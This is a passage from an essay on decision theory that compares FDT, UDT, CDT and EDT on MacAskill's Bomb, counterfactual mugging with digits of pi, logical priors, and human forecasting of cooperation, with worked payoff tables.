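$1,000,000 × 10⁻²⁴ = $10⁻¹⁸

An agent that always takes Right loses $100. Under the prior, Left is the better policy unless death is worse than losing $10²⁶. The prior rule keeps that policy even when the agent sees the bomb, so under this rule the agent should take the box with the bomb in it. FDT also recommends Left, because if the procedure returned "Left", the simulation would almost certainly have returned it too, and the box would be empty. Followers of CDT and EDT take Right and pay the $100.

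Bomb is more extreme than the hitchhiker's problem and has a different structure. The table compares the results in each branch. Both agents in the lower rows take Left if they find it empty.

| Policy | Predictor right | Predictor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the driver in the city | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 |
| Refuse to pay in the city | −$1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take Left on seeing a bomb | $0 | −$1,000,000 |
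| Take Right on seeing a bomb | −$100 | $0 |

Someone could reasonably pay the driver and still refuse to take Left on seeing the bomb. A traveller who pays is in the city because the driver predicted correctly, and being someone who pays has saved their life. An agent that takes Left on seeing a bomb is facing one because the predictor was wrong, and its policy helps only in a branch that did not happen. In this respect Bomb resembles counterfactual mugging, but with odds of about 10²⁴ to 1 instead of an even chance.

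The narrower rule discards only information that depends on the agent's output. The bomb and the note both depend on the simulation's answer, so the agent ignores them and takes Left. The agent refuses to give Omega $100 but is willing to burn to death, which is a strange combination.

### What the simulation sees

MacAskill doesn't specify what the simulation sees in the left box, and a commenter pointed out that the answer can depend on it. If the simulation sees an empty box, the best policy is to take Left when it is empty and Right when it holds a bomb. The predictor then almost always forecasts Left and leaves the box empty. If it mistakenly plants a bomb, the agent loses only $100. The expected loss is $10⁻²², which is less than the $10⁻¹⁸ from always taking Left. So under the prior rule, an agent that sees a bomb should take Right, as everyone else recommends. The theories disagree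 only if the simulation also sees a bomb.

The note raises a similar problem. A predictor who always left a truthful note would not be reliable, because an agent could do the opposite of whatever the note predicted. One commenter concluded that notes must be extremely rare or often false, and that FDT nearly always recommends Right once the problem includes such notes. Another thought the correct choice depends on what the note means. If the predictor forecast Right whatever notes the agent might read, she has malfunctioned and the agent should take Right. If she forecast what the agent would do on reading this very note, the agent should take Left. MacAskill's argument depends on the second reading, which would be easy to make explicit in his story.

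### Guaranteed payoffs and lost bets

MacAskill bases his objection on a principle he calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*. If an agent is certain of the state of the world and of what each act will yield, it should choose the act that yields the most. He thinks any plausible decision theory must respect this, and FDT doesn't. If someone objects that nobody is ever entirely certain of a fact about the world, he thinks a similar principle for near certainty would do just as well.

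Schwarz makes the same complaint using a case of blackmail. Someone can ruin you by revealing a secret, but a single payment of $1 will stop them. They are very good at predicting who will pay, and you will never be in such a situation again. FDT recommends refusing, since people who would refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz replies that you are already being blackmailed, so you can no longer choose not to be. He thinks that how a situation came about is generally irrelevant to what you should do in it. He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts.

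Demski compares the agent in front of the bomb to a gambler who took a bet with a one in a trillion trillion chance of losing, lost, and complains that it was a bad bet. The problem gives these odds, and almost everyone who would take Left finds the box empty and keeps their $100. He thinks a decision problem should come with an account of how agents get into it, which supplies the prior for judging them. If MacAskill had said only that one box has a bomb in it and the other costs $100, a follower of FDT would take Right.

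The comparison is imperfect because a gambler who has lost has no further choice to make, whereas the agent in front of the bomb hasn't lost anything yet and can still avoid it by paying $100. The agent is more like a gambler deciding whether to honour an unenforceable debt from a bet they never agreed to.

MacAskill doubts that the prior is a sensible standard at all. Suppose your prior was that you prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but you have since tasted both and prefer hummus. He thinks that judging by the prior would mean ordering avocado. Demski gives the answer that applied to the worthless ticket, which is that a policy can depend on what you learn. The best policy is to order whichever sandwich you turn out to like. The example is therefore no objection to the prior rule, but it doesn't support the rule in Bomb either, because there the observation depends on the policy.

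### "You can't know whether you are the simulation"

*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) denies that the agent takes Left knowing that it will burn. It argues that, as in the mugging with a simulation, the agent may be the simulation, in which case taking Left leaves the real box empty. The post compares MacAskill's objection to asking what someone should do if a coin landed tails, when they can't tell how it landed.

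As in the mugging, this doubt disappears if the predictor analyses the agent's brain instead of simulating it. But FDT would still recommend Left, as one commenter pointed out, and another confirmed that FDT does not require agents to wonder whether they are simulations. So the post's argument can't explain FDT's verdict in general, even if it works in MacAskill's version.

It is doubtful even there. An agent that cares only about itself can reason that if it is a simulation, it will stop existing whatever it chooses, and if it is real, Left will kill it, so it should take Right. The commenter who asked what the simulation sees also made this point under MacAskill's post, and added that UDT can't represent such selfish values. UDT's utility function ranks whole histories of the world, and nothing in a history marks which person is "me". Someone replied that a selfish person would bind themselves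 to Left before opening their eyes, but agreed that a person who hadn't done so would be rational to take Right.

Suppose the agent cares only about the real person, and follows CDT with thirding. If it expects to take Right on seeing a bomb, the simulation and the real person will almost certainly both see one, so it has a credence of ½ that it is the simulation and ½ that it is the real person. Switching to Left would save the real person $100 in the first case but kill them in the second, so the agent stays with Right. If it expects to take Left, the real person sees a bomb only once in 10²⁴ runs, so the agent is practically certain that it is the simulation and stays with Left. Both policies are ratifiable, so uncertainty about whether it is a simulation cannot lead an agent to switch from Right to Left.

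### Who ends up better off

Defenders of FDT argue that it gets better results, since followers of CDT and EDT almost always find box B empty in the transparent-box problem and die in the desert in the hitchhiker problem. Lewis (1981), in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, had already answered this kind of objection for the opaque box. He replied that those who took both boxes never had a choice of a million, because the riches were "reserved for the irrational". EDT's defenders could raise the objection against CDT in the original problem, but it applies to EDT as well when the boxes are transparent.

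Greene thinks the two sides are running different experiments. If we vary the act and hold the contents of the boxes fixed, taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more than taking one. If we vary the theory the agent follows and let the predictor respond, theories that recommend taking one box yield about $1 million. Both results are correct, and the dispute is about which experiment measures rationality. Schwarz prefers to judge a theory by how it does in each decision problem, however the agent came to face it. By that standard, CDT does better than FDT with transparent boxes, blackmail and the bomb. A reader objected that followers of FDT hardly ever face those choices. Schwarz granted that selfish agents who follow FDT often do better on average across a population, but he doesn't think a theory should be judged by that average.

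He also gives a case where he thinks they do worse on either measure. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to believe his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. He would rather exist in misery than not exist, and if FDT recommended having no children, he probably wouldn't exist. FDT therefore recommends that he have children, even though he already exists. A follower of CDT in his place stays childless and is happier. The reader replied that FDT makes the man's own existence more likely, which is the same defence as in the desert case. It is harder to accept here because the man has to set aside the fact that he was born.

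MacAskill would keep CDT for acts and apply the same standard separately to characters and rules. He thinks one should be the sort of person who pays the driver, if drivers can tell who will pay, even though paying is the wrong act, which is close to Parfit's position. Demski objects that the best procedures should lead to the best policies, and the best policies to the best acts, but CDT would advise its own followers to adopt a different procedure for future problems.

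*Reframing LessWrong Style Decision Theory as Commitment* (2026) proposes a compromise that keeps FDT's practical recommendations but bases them on something outside decision theory, akin to cooperating with one's past self. This makes the verdict on Bomb easier to understand, since one can see why a person might die for a commitment. But MacAskill's agent made no commitment, and the predictor may have died before the agent was born, so the agent would have to be cooperating with a past self that never considered the matter.

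### What each side has to assume

The critics have to assume that what an agent can see fixes its options, even when the agent sees it only because of a prediction about how it would respond. To be consistent, they must also say that a selfish traveller who has reached the city should not pay the driver. Most accept this, and say that a traveller left to die in the desert because the driver predicts he won't pay is merely unlucky, since all his choices would have been rational. They can't appeal to the horror of the bomb alone, because their principle applies equally when only $1,000 is at stake.

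The defenders have to assume that the odds in the problem statement still apply to an agent that has seen the result, and that death has a finite dollar value. They also need the agent to have trusted the predictor almost completely before it looked. Let s be the prior probability that the predictor is really a murderer who plants a bomb whatever she predicts. Taking Left on seeing a bomb then costs about s × $1,000,000 in expectation and saves about $100, so it is the better policy only if s is below 1 in 10,000. An agent that began with more doubt than that should take Right even if it never updates.

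## When the coin is a fact of arithmetic

Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009) replaces the coin with a digit of pi. Omega says it has worked out the 10,000th decimal digit, which is 8. Because 8 is even, Omega asks the agent for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, provided the agent would have paid on an even digit.

Before calculating the digit, an agent that knows nothing about it gives each parity a probability of ½. This is *logical uncertainty*, not knowing what follows from things one already accepts. At these odds, paying is worth the familiar $4,950. Once the agent has calculated that the digit is even, the odd branch contradicts arithmetic, rather than merely being something that didn't happen, so an agent that pays gives up $100 for the sake of an impossible situation.

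Nesov thinks this makes no difference, because the even odds on his original coin also reflected only what the agent didn't know. A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, a later post about the same problem, imagines a safe that contains some ordinary fact about the world and opens for anyone who solves a certain sum. Not knowing what is in the safe then feels like not knowing the answer to the sum. But someone who opens the safe can still describe a consistent world in which it held something else. Nobody can describe a consistent world in which the 10,000th digit is odd, and Omega seems to need such a description to make its prediction.

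### What Omega could simulate

Suppose the digit Omega asks about is odd. To decide whether to hand over the $10,000, Omega has to find out what the agent would do if the digit were even. If the agent can't calculate the digit, Omega can tell a copy of the agent that it is even and see whether the copy pays.

If the agent can calculate the digit, the copy will discover that it is odd. One commenter concluded that the problem is then not well defined, because nobody can verify that an odd digit is even. An agent could profit by paying only when its calculation contradicts Omega. If the digit is even, the real agent finds that Omega is right and keeps its $100. If the digit is odd, the copy finds that Omega is wrong, realises that this is a test and agrees to pay, so the real agent gets $10,000. *Doubts about Updatelessness* describes an agent that does this and calls the result the best outcome.

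Nesov's Omega prevents this by altering the copy. Suppose the agent's program has a routine that calculates digits of pi, and an instruction to pay if the result is odd. The 10,001st digit is 5, so the unaltered program would pay. Omega replaces the routine's result with "even" and runs the rest of the program. The altered program does not pay, so the real agent gets nothing.

| Policy | Value by the prior if the copy finds the true digit | Value by the prior if Omega alters the copy's result |
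|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $4,950 | $4,950 |
| Pay only if the calculation contradicts Omega | $5,000 | $0 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

If the alteration works with probability k, the policy in the middle row is worth (1 − k) × $5,000. It is better than always paying only if k is below 1%.

The program is easy to alter if the digit enters it at a single point. Nesov admits that it may not, and says that the meaning of the question must then determine what to change. *Doubts about Updatelessness* considers an agent that estimates digits in many ways at once. Some of its calculations are encrypted, some use random sampling, and some check themselves and report an error if tampered with. To deceive this agent consistently, Omega would have to change facts connected with the digit, then facts connected with those, and eventually all of mathematics.

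If Omega altered only the calculations it could find, one agent might get $10,000 and another nothing because the first calculates where Omega doesn't look. The post describes this problem as unfair because it rewards how an agent thinks rather than what it does. That complaint is reasonable for agents whose choice depends on their own calculation, but it doesn't apply to an agent that always pays, because that agent gives the same answer whatever Omega alters.

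An agent that knows about the alterations also has reason to doubt its own arithmetic. One of Nesov's commenters pointed out that a result of "even" could mean either that the digit is even or that Omega has changed the program. The agent can then update and still pay, because it may be the simulation.

Omega could also reason about the agent's program without running it. Anything follows from a false statement, so if the digit is odd, there is a proof that the agent would pay if it were even and another that it would refuse. A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* suggested that Omega use the shorter proof. If the program plainly pays, the proof of this takes only a few steps, whereas the misleading proof must include a calculation of the digit. Another commenter asked why an agent should lose money because a digit happens to have a short calculation. The answer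 was that a mathematical fact may be able to replace a coin only if it is harder to settle than simple questions about the agent.

### An agent that writes its successor

Even if Omega can make its prediction, an agent that has checked the digit may wonder why it should pay. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* gives an argument about a program that has to write its own successor. The program can't calculate the digit, but the successor, which will face Omega, can. Since the program gives each parity a probability of ½, it should write a successor that pays, even though the parity will be as obvious to the successor as 2 + 2 = 4.

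The successor can't simply avoid calculating the digit. If someone offers it an even $100 bet on the digit's parity and lets it choose a side, it breaks even on average by guessing but wins $100 by calculating first. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) therefore looks for a rule under which an agent calculates the digit for an ordinary bet but pays in the mugging regardless. The prior rule can recommend both, since a policy can use the calculation for the bet and ignore it in the mugging. But the rule has to rank policies using the odds that someone who doesn't know the digit would assign.

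UDT as Dai first described it doesn't settle whether the agent should pay. The agent does not condition on its inputs, but it does use any mathematics it works out while deciding. So it would pay if Omega only told it that the digit was even, but might refuse if it calculated the digit itself before choosing. *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* (2017) says of the version with a digit that "we have no satisfactory account of logical updatelessness".

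### Whose ignorance to plan from

A follower of the prior rule has to decide which state of knowledge to use when choosing its policy. If it uses its current knowledge, which includes the fact that the digit is 8, it refuses to pay, just as an updating agent would. But the program that wrote it would have preferred that it pay.

The agent could instead use what it knew when Omega fixed the terms. A causal reason to choose that moment is that it was the last time a commitment could have affected the prediction. An agent that didn't know the digit then would have committed to paying, and one that knew it was even would have committed to refusing. So two agents that know the same things now may have to act differently because one calculated the digit a day earlier.

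Whether it helps to have done the sum early depends on what Omega holds fixed. *Doubts about Updatelessness* illustrates this with two bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, which match 75% of the time. Omega charges the agent $1 if the second bit is 0, and pays $2 if it is 1 and the agent would have paid on a 0. An agent that always pays expects

½ × $2 − ½ × $1 = $0.50

The agent may look at the first bit before the game. If it does so, and is willing to pay only when that bit is 1, it expects

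½ × (0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1) = $0.625

This works if Omega leaves the first bit unchanged when it asks what the agent would do on a 0. If Omega also sets the first bit to 0, the copy refuses every time, and the agent loses $0.125 on average. According to the post, an agent should learn all it can about the facts Omega will leave unchanged and choose a policy for the rest. The right starting point then depends on Omega's method, not on a date, but the agent may have no idea what that method is.

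The remaining option is to choose the policy from a standpoint before any calculation. This avoids picking an arbitrary moment, but it has trouble with very simple facts. Suppose Omega says, "1 + 1 is 2, which is even, so please give me $100. If it had been odd, I would have given you $10,000." A commenter under Nesov's post asked how anyone could work out what would happen if 0 were odd. Nesov replied that altering such a fact would be hard and unintuitive because so much else depends on it, but he saw no difference in principle.

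A more basic problem is that an agent that doesn't yet know what 1 + 1 is can't work out that ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 is positive. Its ignorance gives it the required odds but also stops it from finding the policy that is best by them. Demski and Scott Garrabrant observe more generally in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that UDT needs an earlier self able to foresee every situation. An earlier self with less computing power than the present one usually can't do that.

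A natural compromise is to pay only if the fact was hard enough that one's recent self didn't know it. The commenter on Lucky Omega who identified with their self of a moment earlier took this view. On this view, one should pay when the coin is a remote digit and refuse when it is 1 + 1, as most people would. A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* gives some support for refusing in the simple case, noting that even a CDT agent that can bind itself would not have committed to paying, because it would already have known the answer. But the compromise doesn't specify how recent the earlier self has to be. Everyone was once too young to know what 1 + 1 is, and an agent that calculated the 10,000th digit a minute ago has a recent self that knows the digit.

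*A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (Dai, 2012) raises the same question about two parties who want to build one AI to serve both their goals. They could fix the weight of each party's goals now, although the weights will probably look wrong once the parties know more of the relevant mathematics. They could let the AI set the weights later, when it knows more. Or they could bargain as if they knew even less than they do.

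### The missing prior

Even a theorist who has chosen a starting point needs probabilities for mathematical statements. Under the usual laws of probability, an agent that is certain of the axioms of arithmetic can't give ½ to the digit being odd, because the axioms already settle the digit. So the prior has to give weight to inconsistent theories whose inconsistency is hard to find. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* reports three attempts to build such a prior.

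The first adds statements to a theory one at a time, choosing at random between each statement and its negation, and rejects a choice only if a short proof shows that it leads to a contradiction. But the process can get stuck, because short proofs may show that a statement and its negation both lead to contradictions. Going back to adjust the earlier probabilities might make them oscillate forever.

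In the second attempt, each theory's score is the proportion of consistency checks it passes. A then counts as implying B if adding B to A doesn't lower the best score available. This gives strange results for statements that the usual axioms of arithmetic can neither prove nor refute. For example, the axioms imply, by this definition, both that they are consistent and that they are not.

The last attempt, which the workshop considered successful, picks proofs at random and favours short ones. It draws them from several theories, including one that adds "the billionth digit of pi is even" to the usual axioms and one that adds the opposite. For each program B that the agent could run next, it looks at the random proofs that derive a payoff from the assumption that it runs B. It takes the proportion that derive a given payoff as the probability of that payoff. Because the agent chooses a program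 and not an answer, it can choose to calculate the digit for an ordinary bet and to pay without calculating it in the mugging. But someone still has to decide how much weight each theory gets, and the post leaves open whether the right decision theory should work like this.

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) takes a more practical approach. It uses a *logical inductor*, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. The post uses the probabilities from an early stage to choose a policy that the later stages carry out. It calls this "just a dirty trick" that provides no insight.

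### Priors that catch up

More recent work asks whether an agent should keep the same prior forever. In his 2024 post *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Demski imagines that Omega comes back every week and asks for another $100 because of the same digit. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given the agent $10,000 for every week in which it predicted payment. Paying has an expected value of $4,950 a week at the original odds, so an agent that follows UDT never stops. After a hundred weeks it has lost $10,000 for the sake of an impossible branch. An agent that decides using what its recent self knew would pay once or twice and then stop.

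Demski considers a rule he calls *Eventual Learning*. The agent applies UDT with the probabilities it held at some earlier time, and that earlier time keeps moving forward without limit. If the earlier time is always ten weeks in the past, the agent pays for about ten weeks and then refuses. By the original odds, its expected gain over never paying is $49,500, and it gives up $4,950 in every later week. Demski uses the rule to show what UDT lacks, and doesn't insist that rational agents must follow it.

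His main reason for letting the prior change is that an agent's first prior is likely to be bad. To learn about an unfamiliar world, an agent has to start by taking many strange possibilities seriously. Suppose it gives a probability of ½ to ending up in a world of lizards who reward anyone whose policy is to update. If the agent keeps that prior and the reward is more than $4,950, it should refuse to pay Omega on Earth, however sure it now is that there are no lizards. The objection resembles the one about No-mega, except that here the agent considers the rival rewarder only because of its early ignorance.

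Demski also gives the other side's reply, that an agent that updates will want to rewrite itself so that it stops updating. He answers that, as far as he knew, nobody had proved that agents following UDT wouldn't change their own rule. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches some basic results about when agents keep their properties over time, covering several versions of UDT.

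*Geometric UDT* (Demski 2025) gives a definite rule for choosing a fairer prior. In its example, an AI thinks people are equally likely to value rainbows or puppies. Rainbows would be worth 100 in each world and puppies 90, because people want whichever they value just as much in the world where the other hypothesis is true. By the prior, making rainbows in both worlds is worth ½ × 200 = 100, while finding out what people value and making that is worth ½ × 100 + ½ × 90 = 95. A follower of UDT therefore makes rainbows even after it learns that people want puppies.

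Demski instead has the two hypotheses bargain. Each must get at least what it would get from an agent that updates, and the chosen policy maximises the product of their gains above that level. The agent cannot make only rainbows, because that would leave the puppy hypothesis with nothing. Demski believes the same method can handle uncertainty about which prior is correct.

The method gives little support to paying in Nesov's problem. If the two hypotheses are that the digit is even and that it is odd, an updating agent gets nothing under either. An agent that pays would lose $100 under "even", so that hypothesis has no reason to agree. Demski saw this difficulty in 2024 and suggested that paying might be part of a larger bargain. In the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, an agent that pays on both results gains under both hypotheses, so both would agree to it.

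### Who picked the digit

The figure of $4,950 depends on Omega not having chosen the digit for its parity. One of Nesov's readers objected that Omega could know the digit beforehand and so reliably take people's money. Nesov answered that Omega isn't trying to win and would run the game whether the digit was even or odd.

An agent that pays needs some reason to believe that the digit was chosen fairly. An honest predictor that tosses a coin risks losing the toss, but a swindler with a table of digits can look up an even one before making the offer. He never asks about an odd digit, so nobody can catch him breaking his promise about them. An agent that always pays him loses $100 each time. If f is the prior probability that the digit was chosen fairly, paying is better when f × $4,950 exceeds (1 − f) × $100, which means f must be above about 0.02. But a swindler can make the offer as often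 as he likes, and the agent should refuse if it expects more than about 50 rigged offers for every fair one.

The discussion under *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* considers what would count as evidence that the game is fair. Omega could toss a physical coin to decide whether to ask about an odd digit or an even one, so that Omega gains no advantage from knowing the digit. The agent could also name the position of the digit before hearing about the game.

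A good explanation for the choice of digit might be enough to treat it as random. One commenter proposed a game that uses the 10¹⁰th digit, because people have ten fingers, and gives a reward if the digit is 0, 2 or 5. Another said that if they could verify that this was the only reason for the choice, they would treat the probability of the reward as 0.3, even if the game used the 10th digit, which anyone can look up. This is hard to verify, because many rules sound just as innocent and a swindler could try them until he found one that suited him. The second commenter also thought that with verified randomness, an agent should keep paying even when the answer is as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4, because nobody could use the game to drain its money.

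A random choice of position also removes most of the other difficulties. Nesov noted that if the position is random, it plays the role of the coin. Suppose a public lottery draws position 10,001, whose digit is odd. Omega can find out what the agent would do on an even digit by telling a copy that the lottery drew position 10,000. The copy can check that digit and will find that it is even. Omega has to mislead the copy about the lottery, but not about pi, and the other branch is possible because the lottery could have drawn a different number.

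When the question is drawn at random, the difficulty of the sum doesn't matter either. Suppose Omega draws two small numbers at random and asks for $100 whenever their sum is even. If it draws 1 and 1, the agent knows the answer at once, but by the odds before the draw it should still pay. The view that an agent should pay only when the fact is hard to work out therefore applies only when nobody drew the question at random. In that case the agent's odds come entirely from its own past ignorance, which a better-informed predictor can exploit.

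## What follows for ordinary decisions

A woman who follows UDT buys a lottery ticket, sees that it has lost, and throws it away. She follows the policy that is best by her prior probabilities, which is to cash a winning ticket and throw away a losing one. The lottery company did not predict what she would do with a losing ticket, so her choice could not have changed what a winning one paid. She would therefore do the same if she updated on the result.

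A bet on a coin she has watched works the same way. Suppose a friend who wasn't watching offers her an even $10 bet and lets her pick the side. Picking the side she saw is worth $10, while always picking heads is worth nothing on average. A commenter on Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) gives a simpler case, in which an agent should press a red button on seeing a red light and a blue button on seeing a blue one. CDT, EDT and UDT all recommend this.

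A medical test result leaves some doubt about the facts. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and the test is positive for 90% of those who have it and 10% of those who don't. Treatment adds 100 units of value for a patient with the disease and subtracts 10 for every patient treated. After a positive result, the chance of disease is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09) = ½, so treatment has an expected value of ½ × 100 − 10 = 40. After a negative result, the chance is about 1.2%, and treatment loses nearly 9 on average.

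| Policy | Expected value by the prior |
|---|---|
| Accept treatment only after a positive result | +7.2 |
| Accept treatment after either result | 0 |
| Refuse treatment after either result | 0 |
| Accept treatment only after a negative result | −7.2 |

A patient is not following the prior rule if they refuse treatment after a positive result because only 10% of people have the disease. Someone who sits through a bad film because they paid for the ticket is not following the rule either, since the better policy when they bought the ticket was already to leave if the film was bad.

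An agent that updates has the same reason as one that doesn't to buy home insurance for $1,000 a year, even though most owners never have a fire, because both pay before they know whether there will be one. Insurance would become counterfactual mugging if the request for payment came afterwards. Suppose a rich acquaintance asks a homeowner for $1,000 at the end of a year without a fire. If the house had burned down, he would have given the owner $300,000, provided he predicted that the owner would pay after a year without a fire. Paying is the better policy by the prior if the chance of a fire was above 1 in 301, but an owner who updates refuses. Real insurers collect the premium first, so they don't need to predict who would pay afterwards.

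### A card game in which silence gives the secret away

A forecast can matter even without a being like Omega. In a card game from Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency*, Alice receives a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability p that the card is high. Alice loses p² dollars. Bob loses p² dollars if the card is low and (1 − p)² dollars if it is high. If his credence in a high card is b, his expected loss is b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p², which is lowest when p equals b, so he does best to state what he believes.

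Alice plays only once, and her card is low. If she shows it, Bob says 0 and she loses nothing. Bob can't read her face from the next room, but he is good at working out how she thinks. If he knows that she would show a low card, he will conclude that any card she hides is high.

| Alice's policy | Loss with a low card | Loss with a high card | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show only a low card | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |
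| Show only a high card | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |
| Always show the card | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |
| Never show the card | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.25 |

Bob's stated probability, p, averages ½ under every policy, because half the cards are high and he reasons correctly. With that average fixed, the average of p² is lowest when p never varies, so Alice does best if Bob learns nothing. If she shows a low card with probability s, her average loss is 1/(2(2 − s)) dollars. This rises from $0.25 when s = 0 to $0.50 when s = 1, so showing a low card even occasionally costs her money.

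Demski and Garrabrant call the game equivalent to counterfactual mugging. Hiding the low card costs Alice 25 cents but would have saved her 75 cents if the card had been high. Followers of CDT and EDT show the card because they know it is low. A follower of UDT hides it, which lets her keep her card secret when it is high.

The result depends on how well Bob understands Alice. If he would believe the same thing about her whatever her policy was, she should show a low card, since this would not affect what he thinks when she hides a high one. Suppose instead that he judges whether she never shows her card or shows only low ones, is right with probability r, and never doubts his judgement. Her average loss is then r/4 + (1 − r) if she never shows her card, and r/2 + (1 − r)/8 if she shows only low ones. Never showing her card is better when r is above 7/9, or about 78%.

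A similar problem can come up at work when a manager asks an employee whether she is looking for another job. She isn't, and it would help her to say so. But if the manager can tell that she would always say so when it was true, her silence would have revealed a job search if she had been looking. To prevent that, she has to decline to answer even when she isn't looking. A press officer who never confirms or denies reports follows the same policy, but has a reason that an updating agent can share, because a denial today would make silence next week more revealing. This reason doesn't apply to Alice, who will never play again.

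### The neighbour who asks for his $100

In an example from the comments on *Counterfactual Mugging*, Bob buys one of the last two lottery tickets for an absent friend, the ticket loses, and Bob asks the friend for his $100 back. One commenter thought this was exactly analogous to Omega's request. Whether it is depends on what Bob would have done if he had expected the friend to refuse.

Suppose the friend would gladly repay the $100 out of a $10,000 win. If Bob would have bought the ticket anyway, always repaying him is worth ½ × $9,900 − ½ × $100 = $4,900 by the prior, while repaying him only after a win is worth $4,950, so the friend should keep the $100 after a loss under the prior rule. But if Bob buys only for people he expects to repay him after a loss, someone who would repay only after a win gets no ticket if Bob judges them correctly. If Bob's forecast is right with probability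 r, always repaying is better when r × $4,900 exceeds (1 − r) × $4,950, which happens when r is above about 0.503.

Most people who would repay Bob are probably thinking of the friendship or future favours instead. Each reason to repay him can exist without the others, and changing the story can remove it.

| Reason to repay Bob | What would remove it |
|---|---|
| Repetition | The two will never deal with each other again |
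| Reputation | Nobody else will ever hear about it |
| Gratitude | Bob was acting only for his own profit |
| Policy | Bob would have bought the ticket even if he expected a refusal |

An agent that updates can act on the first three reasons. It may want future favours or a good name, or it may care about being grateful, and it can act on any of these while accepting that the ticket lost. Only the last reason requires the prior rule. To isolate it, we can imagine that Bob is a stranger who buys tickets for a fee, predicts without sentiment who will repay him, and is about to leave the country. The friend then knows that repaying will cost $100 and bring nothing in return.

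Some people will still feel that they owe him the money, but that feeling may come from repeated dealings with the same people. Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) write that repeated encounters, often over decades, were a stable part of life for ancestral humans. Natural selection favours reciprocating only if the future exchanges this makes possible are worth more than the immediate gain from cheating. If an exchange could happen only once, the equilibrium strategy would be to always cheat. If the inclination to repay a stranger comes from ongoing relationships, it is weak evidence for the prior rule.

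### How accurate a human forecaster has to be

The accuracy of 0.505 that Nesov's problem requires depends on the size of the prize. Suppose that paying still costs $100 after tails, but the prize after heads is Z dollars, and the forecaster is right with probability r about payers and refusers alike. By the same calculation, paying is the better policy when

r > 0.5 + 50/Z

| Prize after heads | Accuracy above which paying is better |
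|---|---|
| $10,000 | 0.505 |
| $1,000 | 0.55 |
| $500 | 0.60 |
| $200 | 0.75 |
| $100 | None, since even a perfect forecaster only lets payers break even |

These figures assume a fair coin. If the chance of heads is only 10%, the threshold for a $10,000 prize rises to 0.545, because the agent pays, on average, nine times for each chance at the prize.

A forecaster can also be right most of the time without giving anyone a reason to pay. If 80% of people would pay, a forecaster who predicts that everyone will pay is right 80% of the time, but people who would refuse then collect the prize as often as people who would pay. Let t be the probability that the forecaster predicts payment from someone who would pay, and f the same probability for someone who wouldn't. Paying is better when t − f is greater than 100/Z, where Z is the prize in dollars. The gap must exceed 1 percentage point for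 a $10,000 prize and 50 points for a $200 prize.

In a 1993 experiment by Frank, Gilovich and Regan, people who talked briefly before a prisoner's dilemma, knowing that the game would follow, predicted each other's choices better than chance. *We can see inside* (Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, 2016) reports three more studies of this kind and combines them with all the other known replications. The combined data confirmed the original finding, even though the players had an incentive to deceive each other.

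Nesov's agent, however, hears about the game only after the forecast. *Counterfactual Mugging* is therefore closer to the experiment in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, where strangers chatted first and learned only later that they would play. Guessers could not pick out defectors from the small talk, whether they were the players' partners, other people from the conversation, or outsiders who did or didn't know about the game. The contrast with the announced games suggests that people may reveal more about a choice when they have it in mind.

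Schniter and Shields (2024), in *Better-than-chance prediction of cooperative behaviour from first and second impressions*, used short videos of students recorded just before they played a repeated game. People around the world guessed each student's first-round choice after seeing a video, a photograph, or neither. They then saw how the student had played and guessed the second-round choice. Because the game was repeated, it is closer to ordinary social life than Nesov's single request.

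A small advantage over chance could be enough when the prize is a hundred times the cost, but a $200 prize requires a much larger one. The experiments also tested choices that the players went on to make, whereas in the mugging the forecaster has to predict how someone would respond to bad news that they never receive. A human forecaster who pays out after heads never finds out whether the winner would have paid after tails, and so has little chance to learn from mistakes.

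People may also try to mislead the forecaster. A commenter on Soto's post considers a prize of $1,000 and a cost of $100. Someone the forecaster correctly identifies as a payer expects $450, and someone it mistakes for a payer expects $500, so deception adds at most $50. Trying to deceive the forecaster is better than being reliably recognised as a payer only if the deception works more than 90% of the time. The commenter points out that a person could make their choice very hard to forecast, for instance by basing it on obscure details of their past, and that nobody would spend more than part of the $1,000 on working it out. But being hard to forecast doesn't help someone who needs the forecaster to expect payment.

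Soares, in *Newcomblike problems are the norm*, argues that people read one another well enough for forecasts to matter all the time. People form impressions of strangers almost at once, and faces and voices reveal things that people can't easily control. When Soares worked at Google, he presented the same project differently to different team leads, based on what he thought would persuade each one. He stresses that such knowledge need not be accurate. It only has to vary with what the person will do, and the gap between t and f measures that variation.

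One of his examples is a job interview. A candidate who comes across as confident gets a job worth $100,000. One who comes across as shy gets nothing if they act timidly, and loses $10 by being laughed at if they act boldly. Candidates who will act boldly look confident from the start, and those who will act timidly look shy. A follower of CDT acts timidly, because acting boldly can't change the first impression and might get them laughed at.

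The interview case, like Newcomb's problem with a closed box, is mainly a dispute about which consequences to attribute to an act. The candidate doesn't know what the interviewer thinks, so a follower of EDT can update on everything they know and still act boldly. Updating matters only if the candidate can see that the interviewer has already decided against them. Acting boldly then just loses $10, so a follower of EDT who updates becomes timid too. Judged by the prior, it is still better to have a policy of acting boldly even in that situation, provided the first impression reflects that policy just over half the time.

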